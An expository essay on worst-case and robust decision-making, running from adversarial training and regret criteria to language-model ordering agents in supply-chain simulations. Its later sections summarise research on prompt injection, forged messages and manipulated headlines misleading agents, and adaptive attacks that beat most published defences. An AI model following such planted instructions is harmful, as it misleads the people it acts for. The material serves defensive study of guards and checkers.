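Worst-case training reduced reward in ordinary conditions by 32% to 72%. Few robots are attacked in half of their runs, so this is a poor tradeoff unless a failure does much more harm than its effect on reward indicates.

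In Li and colleagues' restricted model, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one, so in theory protection should not have reduced ordinary performance. They attribute the reduction to training. Training improves a policy in small steps towards higher reward, but the strongest adversary drastically lowers the reward of every fragile policy. This leaves good robust policies as local optima separated by regions of very low reward, and training stops at the first optimum it reaches. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution.

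The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains policies against a weaker adversary. This adversary changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, without working out which change does the most harm. The full version also mixes in ordinary training. Without an attack, its policies earned 20% more reward than ordinary ones on Hopper and 1.5% more on Walker2d, but 4% less on HalfCheetah and 7% less on Ant. Under the most damaging attack, they earned 1,340 on Hopper, 2,699 on Walker2d, 3,181 on HalfCheetah and 2,825 on Ant, more than the policies trained against the strongest adversary.

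The training method therefore caused most of the loss in ordinary performance in the first experiment. The 20% gain on Hopper probably partly reflects a weak baseline, because all three rival defences also beat the ordinary policy there. The scores under attack may also be too high, since a more thorough search could find more damaging attacks.

Andam and colleagues limit the price in another way. Each training step looks for the policy with the highest ordinary reward among those whose worst-case reward is no lower than before:

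maximise J(π) subject to J_worst(π) ≥ J_worst(π_k).

Here J is the ordinary reward, J_worst is the reward under attack, and π_k is the current policy. In practice the program can only estimate both sides of the constraint, so the worst-case reward may still fall.

### When protection costs nothing

Robust training can improve results on new data because it discourages a rule from relying too heavily on details of its training data. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, give a standard example from linear regression. The analyst chooses coefficients w so that the predictions Aw come close to the outcomes b, where A is a table of measurements. If the adversary can change the table by up to γ, the worst error is

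max over ‖A − A₀‖ ≤ γ of ‖Aw − b‖ = ‖A₀w − b‖ + γ‖w‖.

The first term is the ordinary error on the recorded table A₀, and the second is a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians have long added such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise.

Suppose the shop predicts ice cream sales from two thermometers that nearly always agree. Coefficients of 50 and −49 may fit last summer slightly better than 0.5 and 0.5. But if one thermometer is off by 0.1 degrees, the prediction moves by about 5 units with the first pair and 0.05 with the second. The penalty rules out the first pair, which probably fitted a coincidence. With plenty of clean data, the ordinary fit wouldn't reflect that coincidence either, and the penalty would bring little benefit.

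Removing weights from a network has a similar effect. Pedley and colleagues did this gradually while training policies to resist false readings. They reported up to 25% more certified robustness on three simulated robots, while keeping at least 95% of ordinary performance. The best results came from removing 30% to 50% of the weights on Hopper and Walker2d and 50% to 70% on HalfCheetah. Beyond those levels, performance fell, and on Walker2d robustness also collapsed. They picked the best levels after seeing the test results, and none of their four attacks was a learned adversary, so a designer should expect a smaller gain.

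Robust policies may also cope better when conditions change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that simulated walkers trained against an adversary adopt a lower centre of gravity, and that a 2017 study found adversarial training helped policies transfer from simulation to physical robots. It also reports that algorithms such as SAC, which reward a policy for keeping its actions partly random, provide some robustness without extra work. However, the designer can't set the amount of robustness separately, because it depends on how strongly the algorithm rewards randomness.

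### The Bayesian objection

Under Bayesian decision theory, a planner assigns a probability to every possibility, revises the probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. A Bayesian would object that the min-max rule ignores how likely each case is. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a good one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The min-max rule therefore selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

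Suppose a cancelled train could one day send 400 extra customers into the shop. The range of errors becomes −40 to +400, and the min-max margin rises from 24 to 312. The shop then throws away 312 units on an average day, whether such a cancellation happens once a year or once in a thousand years. If it happens on one day in a thousand, a margin of 20 costs 21.5 a day on average, while the min-max margin costs 312.

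Defenders of min-max reply that nobody knows the probability of a cancelled train. A thousand days without a cancellation are consistent with any probability from zero to 0.3%. That uncertainty matters little if a cancellation costs the shop 1,520, but if it cost 1 million, the average daily loss from cancellations could be anywhere between 0 and 3,000. The Bayesian answer would then depend almost entirely on a probability that the planner had to guess.

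A Bayesian can respond that the cautious shopkeeper is also guessing. A margin of 312 makes sense on average only if the surge is quite likely, and the shopkeeper should have to state that assumption.

Ambiguity sets are a compromise, because they let the planner set an upper limit on a probability without knowing its exact value. If the adversary may give the surge a probability of at most 1%, the best margin is still 20, and the worst average cost is 35. The best margin stays at 20 for any limit below 20%, then jumps to 320 at higher limits. The shopkeeper therefore only needs to know that a surge comes on fewer than one day in five, which is much easier to judge than its exact probability. This is the best reply to the objection, though it doesn't justify the plain min-max rule.

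A planner can also use probabilities for some quantities and the worst case for others. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) considers a doctor choosing a treatment. A Bayesian model estimates how patients respond, while an adversary shifts a measurement such as cholesterol within a range the doctor considers realistic. The method collects the data that would best show which treatment has the highest worst-case benefit. In a synthetic test with three treatments, it did better than five other ways of choosing data, on average and in the worst cases. The test favoured it because one treatment's benefit was designed to vary more smoothly than the others'.

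### Regret, targets and tail risk

Other criteria keep some of the caution of min-max without judging a rule only by its highest loss. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed minimising the worst-case regret:

min over θ of max over x in U of [C(θ, x) − min over θ′ of C(θ′, x)].

Savage thought Wald's criterion too pessimistic. Under his own, a disaster that no rule could have avoided doesn't count against any of them.

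Min-max and worst-case regret can favour different options, as in an example adapted from *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026). Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B normally takes 40 minutes, but takes 5 on one day in ten. Min-max favours A because its longest time is 30 minutes, compared with 40 for B. Worst-case regret favours B because a driver on B loses at most 10 minutes compared with the faster route, while a driver on A could lose 25. Yet B is slower than A both on average, at 36.5 minutes, and in the worst case.

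Satisficing starts from a target cost τ instead of a set, and looks for the rule that meets the target under the largest possible disturbance:

max over θ of the largest r for which C(θ, x) ≤ τ whenever ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ r.

If the shop's owner can bear a cost of 80 in a day, the best margin is 30, which keeps the cost within 80 for any error up to ±50. This is also the min-max margin for that range. The owner has chosen the same kind of rule but specified a sum of money instead of a range of errors, which may be easier.

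A newer version, which Long, Sim and Zhou published in 2023, allows the cost to rise with the size of the error:

minimise α subject to C(θ, x) ≤ τ + α‖x − x̄‖ for every x.

Suppose the owner accepts a cost of 10 when the forecast is exactly right. With errors limited to ±40, the best margin is 10, and each unit of error adds at most 2.75 to the permitted cost.

Limits on tail risk keep the probabilities but pay special attention to bad days. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share 1 − β of cases:

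CVaR_β(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

The designer can minimise the CVaR, or minimise the mean cost while keeping the CVaR below a limit. In the shop, with a margin of 20, the cost averages 40 over the worst third of days. If the owner wants that average to be at most 36, the best margin is 16, and the mean cost over all days rises from 20 to 22.7. CVaR is itself a min-max problem in which the adversary can multiply the probability of any case by up to 1/(1 − β), so it can't protect against events that have zero probability under P₀.

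Researchers also combine these criteria. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) measures how far an ordering policy's CVaR exceeds the lowest CVaR possible for the true demand distribution, then takes the worst excess over all distributions within a bounded range. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) argues that a radius or budget is a poor indicator of the quality of the resulting decision, and sizes the set by regret instead. If the set contained every case in which the original decision has low regret, every other decision would have infinite worst-case regret, and the method could never improve on the original. The paper avoids this by using an upper bound on regret.

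### A planner who knows the size of the error

Each of these methods needs a set, a target or a probability. These are hard to specify for modern machine-learning predictors, because the predictors are usually accurate but have no useful limit on their errors. Kurtz and van Parys call such predictions "wild" and argue that each standard method handles them badly.

A robust planner who wants a valid guarantee has to use the enormous uncertainty set that theory can justify, and the guaranteed bound on loss is then too high to be useful. Satisficing has the same weakness, though less obviously. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under mild conditions, it has a solution that is also a min-max solution for an uncertainty set of some radius, and the satisficing target determines that radius.

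One example of the problem with regret is placing a hub among customers whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from it. Their average dissatisfaction is the squared distance from the hub to their mean location, plus a term for how spread out they are. The hub's location doesn't affect the second term, so regret depends only on the first. A planner who minimizes worst-case regret therefore puts the hub at the centre of all the possible means and ignores how far away the most distant customers could be. In the example, this hub had higher worst-case dissatisfaction than the ordinary one at every size of error, including zero.

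Their alternative compares each rule with a planner who knows the size r of the error but not its direction. If U_r is the set of circumstances within r of the prediction, the rule's shortfall is

A(θ, r) = max over x in U_r of C(θ, x) − min over θ′ of max over x in U_r of C(θ′, x).

Globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO) keeps this shortfall small for every r at once:

minimise α subject to A(θ, r) ≤ αφ(r) for every r.

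The function φ sets how much shortfall the designer accepts at each perturbation size. With φ = 1, the rule's loss exceeds what the informed planner could guarantee by at most α. If φ is the informed planner's worst-case loss, the limit is a percentage of that loss.

The table applies the first version to the shop, with errors of up to 40.

| Margin | Shortfall with no error | Shortfall with errors up to 20 | Shortfall with errors up to 40 |
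|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 96 |
| 19.2 (GARO) | 19.2 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 0 |

With a margin of 19.2, the loss is never more than 19.2 above the informed planner's, and no other margin guarantees a smaller gap. Limiting the gap to a percentage of the informed planner's loss doesn't work here, because that loss is zero when the forecast is perfect (r = 0). No gap would be allowed in that case, so the margin would have to be 0.

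The shop's answer depends only on the two ends of the range. Kurtz and van Parys prove that this holds whenever the worst-case cost grows linearly with r and φ is constant or dome-shaped. In these cases GARO balances the ordinary cost against the cost at the largest error, which is a principled way to pick one point on the frontier. GARO doesn't guarantee a small α, and a large α means that no single decision does well at every size of error.

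In the hub example, GARO's shortfall was at most 0.0458 (in units of squared distance) at every size of error. A larger test used a purchasing problem with 50 items of uncertain cost, in which the planner had to buy a minimum total weight as cheaply as possible. Kurtz and van Parys ran 25 combinations of problem and data set, each with 4,000 observations for planning and 1,000 for testing.

With bell-shaped data, ordinary robust optimization did best with very small sets, at most 12% of the size needed to contain 99% of the data. Those sets contained none of the observations, because with 50 uncertain costs, hardly any real case is close to the average in all of them at once. Their guarantees therefore applied to no observed case. Kurtz and van Parys point out that a designer who picks the set's radius for good performance may end up with a worthless guarantee.

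GARO gave a better balance of average and worst cost than the other methods at most settings, and tighter guarantees over nearly all the test data. When cheap items had the most variable costs, some of its settings beat the ordinary plan on average, probably because the ordinary plan bought items whose costs happened to look low in the sample. With heavy-tailed data, where a few costs are enormous, GARO's settings with the best averages had higher worst costs than most of the other methods. GARO took about 6 seconds per problem on bell-shaped data, while most of the others took a second or less.

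The data were artificial, and the regret method used an approximation because the exact problem is intractable. GARO still needs an upper limit on the error and a choice of φ, and the heavy-tailed results show that the choice of φ matters. So far it covers only single decisions in which the costs are uncertain but the limits are known. This leaves out most of the sequential problems where protection most reduces learned policies' performance in ordinary conditions.

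## Does the approach work for decisions made by language models?

The uncertainty sets described so far all contain numbers, such as demands, delays or sensor readings. A language model that places orders or operates software tools mostly receives text, including instructions, emails, news and notes on its own earlier actions. For instance, the shop's owner could let a model choose the day's margin after reading the forecast, the supplier's messages and the local news.

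Text has no natural measure of distance between inputs. "Demand is now rising" and "Demand is not rising" differ by one letter, while two paraphrases can mean the same thing and share almost no words. A perturbation set defined by the number of changed characters would therefore include reversals of meaning and exclude harmless rewordings.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures the size of a rewording by adding up weights assigned to each kind of change. Swapping synonyms counts as a light change of 0.1, while a heavy change of 0.3 adds reordering, distracting text, paraphrases and corrections. The weights are a convention, so a change of 0.1 may do more damage than one of 0.3. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead lists twelve kinds of disturbance. Information may be missing, redundant or incorrect in any of four places, namely the user's request, the written procedures, the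 notes carried over from earlier steps and the tool descriptions. Each kind covers countless possible texts.

The inner maximum is also hard to compute. Text changes in discrete steps, so a search can't simply follow the slope, and the verifiers described earlier work poorly even on networks a small fraction of a language model's size. Alizadeh and colleagues could search for bad inputs to a language-model router because those inputs were traffic demands with numerical limits. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the same text can lead to different actions. An analyst who finds an input that leads to a bad result has to rerun it many times to learn whether the input or chance was responsible.

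### Language models in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week every player orders from the next one up the chain, and goods typically take two weeks to arrive. The players cannot communicate, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Their shared goal is to keep the total cost of stock and backlog low. Human teams usually produce the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in customer demand causes swings in orders that grow at each step up the chain.

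Dai and colleagues cite this game as evidence that AI agents can run a supply chain more cheaply than people. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) give detailed results in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, which shares an author with *Assured Autonomy*. They put a separate language-model agent in each of the four positions, played the 25-week game 30 times under identical conditions, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. The agents' costs were 80% lower than the students' with the best combination of model, prompt, shared information and spending limit.

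The table shows the results without shared information. The last column is the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
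| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's average cost in the game was 33% lower than the students', which puts the student average near 5,900. Its worst run cost 8,644 under the same game conditions. Qwen-3 4B's orders differed from run to run even when customers wanted exactly 4 units every week, and the differences grew towards the factory and in later weeks. Small early differences change stock and backlogs, which then affect later orders.

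Taking a majority vote over 10 or 100 answers for each order did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule, so averaging their answers cannot recover one. Capping each agent's spending helped, as did training one shared model on simulated games with cost data from all four positions. Training a separate model for each position on its own costs gave worse results than no training. It is uncertain how much the cap reduces average cost, because the paper reports a saving of 22% for Qwen-3 4B in one comparison and 3% in another.

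Students are also a weak benchmark. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested newer models in a similar supply chain and compared them with a base-stock formula, which restocks to a fixed level every day. In calm weather, all four models had costs 4% to 77% higher than the formula's, though lower than those of a rule fitted to how people play.

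### True warnings and altered information

Joo and colleagues then placed a port between the factory and the importer, the next company in the chain. On day 11, a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port. On day 15, an update raises this to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and on day 17 the port either closes for three days or stays open. The stated chances are correct. A planner can ignore a warning, so receiving one should never make a well-chosen rule perform worse on average.

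| Who places the orders | Cost in calm weather | Effect of warnings on average cost | Demand patterns (of 10) where warnings raised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with a small buffer at the importer | 593 | −8 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 | 10 |

All the models except Terra ordered about two to four times the extra stock called for by a rule that covers the expected shortage. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port does not supply them directly. On average, no model's supply chain gained from the warnings, even when the port did close. With Sonnet 5.5, the importer ordered more during the closure, when nothing could arrive.

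Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet are statistically clear, and the test used one prompt wording and a low reasoning setting. Nobody chose the warnings to do harm, so this was not a worst-case test. An adversary who could choose the warnings, including honest ones, could do at least this much damage.

Models can incur such losses even when they understand the situation. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models run an importer for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as a failing supplier or a congested port. Each week the models also wrote down what they thought was wrong. Each model identified 84% to 88% of the problems, typically within a week, but two of them ended with higher costs than a rule that ignored every sign of trouble. These two ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Judging by their records, they seem to have spent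 more on protection than it was worth.

Xu, Han and colleagues applied their twelve kinds of disturbance to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Across ten models, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the benchmark of professional work and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the benchmark of software tools. Scores on undisturbed tasks predicted robustness poorly. On professional work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0 to 80.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much harm as adding or removing a tool, probably because the tool still ran and gave no error. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) adds that tests of single faults do not predict the effect of two faults at once.

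These tests count failed tasks without measuring the loss each failure causes, and they average over sampled changes instead of searching for the worst. Financial tests come closer to measuring operational loss. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a test in which manipulated headlines on a single day lowered trading agents' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) left every market price unchanged and altered only how the data appeared to a pricing agent. Some of these changes sharply reduced profits, and the damage spread because competing agents responded to the agent's distorted price. The study used older models, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

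### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Agents that read outside content also face deliberate attacks. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent will read. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get round the model's restrictions. Developers have mostly tested defences against fixed lists of known attacks. An adaptive test lets the attacker observe the defence and revise the attack, as in the min-max problem, where the attacker moves after the defender.

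*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences, the success rate was as low as 1% on a fixed test and above 95% on the adaptive one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences that did best on fixed tests of a small model still allowed up to 50% of adaptive attacks to succeed.

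An adaptive search can also succeed less often than a fixed list of attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, sometimes has a lower success rate than the standard attacks, mostly against defences that already fail the standard test. Its rules forbid reusing a known attack unchanged, which a real attacker could do. A tester should therefore run both kinds of test and take the higher rate, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. As with KataGo, a defence that stops every existing attack may fail against a newly trained one.

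### A guarantee for a whole conversation

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to replace such tests with a guarantee. They treat a conversation as a state-adversarial MDP, the model of false reports described earlier. The state summarises the conversation so far. At each turn the attacker may alter a reference message by a few characters, five in the main tests. They seek a lower bound on the probability that the conversation stays free of harmful content for k turns, whatever alterations the attacker picks.

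If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, then all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this guarantees only a 60% chance that all ten turns are safe, and 36% for twenty. The bound is loose because it treats every turn as if it were as risky as the riskiest turn. Liu and colleagues therefore sort conversations into groups and use one bound for turns that stay within a group and another for turns that move between groups. Suppose the bounds are 0.98 within a group and 0.7 for a move, and the attacker can force at most three moves in twenty turns. The combined bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ = 0.24, whereas using 0.7 for every turn gives 0.0008.

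They also offer a bound of βᵏ, where β is the lowest probability that a turn is safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe content. If β and p are exact, this bound cannot beat pᵏ, because a turn is never more likely to meet both conditions than to meet one of them. It can look better in practice because the method estimates β and p from samples.

The guarantee covers small changes to characters but not messages with a new meaning. The groups come from harmless conversations, so an attacker may steer towards situations that no group represents. The guarantee also concerns harmful wording, not the consequences of an action. Liu and colleagues tested only models that newer ones have since replaced, so their figures are a poor guide to current systems.

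### Limiting the action instead of the text

Dai and colleagues argue that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". In their design, the model only proposes an action, and a separate system decides whether to carry it out. The designer can then bound the worst case without defining the set of texts the model might receive.

Suppose the model reads a text z and proposes an action a(z). A checker that never reads z replaces the proposal with the nearest action in a permitted set A, written Π(a(z)). For any uncertainty set U of circumstances,

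max over z and over x in U of C(Π(a(z)), x) ≤ max over a in A and x in U of C(a, x).

The right-hand side contains no text, so the earlier search and proof methods apply to it. The result also holds no matter how randomly the model chooses.

In the shop, the checker might allow any margin from 20 to 30. If errors stay within ±40, the worst combination is a margin of 20 and an error of +40, so the day costs at most 80, whatever emails or news reports the model reads. A fixed margin of 24 would limit the cost to 64, so letting the model use what it reads raises the maximum by 16. The limits can also block a good decision. If the model correctly learns that a festival will bring 100 extra customers, the checker still cuts the margin to 30 and the shop loses 280.

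Tests of this design are encouraging but limited. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine ways of keeping secrets under more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, code can recognise a known secret much more easily than a foolish order.

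In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used only one weak model and one such attack, written by hand. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most evidence for such checkers comes from fixed tests, which had also made the earlier defences look strong.

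A designer can also give the model a smaller role. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a language model gathers the facts and an optimizer computes the ordering policy. In 70 simulated inventory problems, this cost less than letting an older model do both. In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (Yang and Baxi, 2026), a language model writes ordering rules as formulas and a solver tunes the numbers in them. After ten rounds, the rules cost 30.0% less on average than tuned base-stock policies across 30 problems. Three of the rules, retuned for 10,064 new problems, still saved about 22%. These are average costs, but an analyst can search for or bound the worst case of an explicit formula, as with any other rule.

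The separate system needs correct data. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an optimizer that recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way, although several shipments had been lost. A language model detected the losses, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210 units. A checker that enforced the optimizer's answer would have blocked this correction.

### What the limits leave open

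An action can satisfy every limit and still be bad. Lee and Park forced their pricing agent to keep its price within a fixed range and change it by at most 15% a round, but much of the damage remained. The lowest price allowed was the cost of the product, so the agent could obey every limit and still make no profit.

Small errors can also add up. When the typhoon forecast worsened, Sonnet 5.5's chain ordered 33 extra units over the five days of warnings, or about 1.7 per company per day. Customers in that simulation want 0 to 8 units a day, so a cap meant to stop extreme orders would probably allow these increases. Monitoring might catch the growing stock, but only after the company has paid for it.

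Dai and colleagues distinguish structural constraints, such as capacity, from semantic ones, such as preferences and fairness. Code can check structural constraints exactly if its data are correct. To check semantic constraints, someone must either turn the judgement into a rule or ask another model to judge, and that model also reads text that an attacker may have written.

Suppose the shop has 20 units left, and a clinic and a restaurant each want all of them. Either sale would be within the stock limit and bring in the same money. If a forged message leads the model to sell to the restaurant, the checker will approve the sale. The owner could add a rule that clinics come first, but would have to think of this case beforehand.
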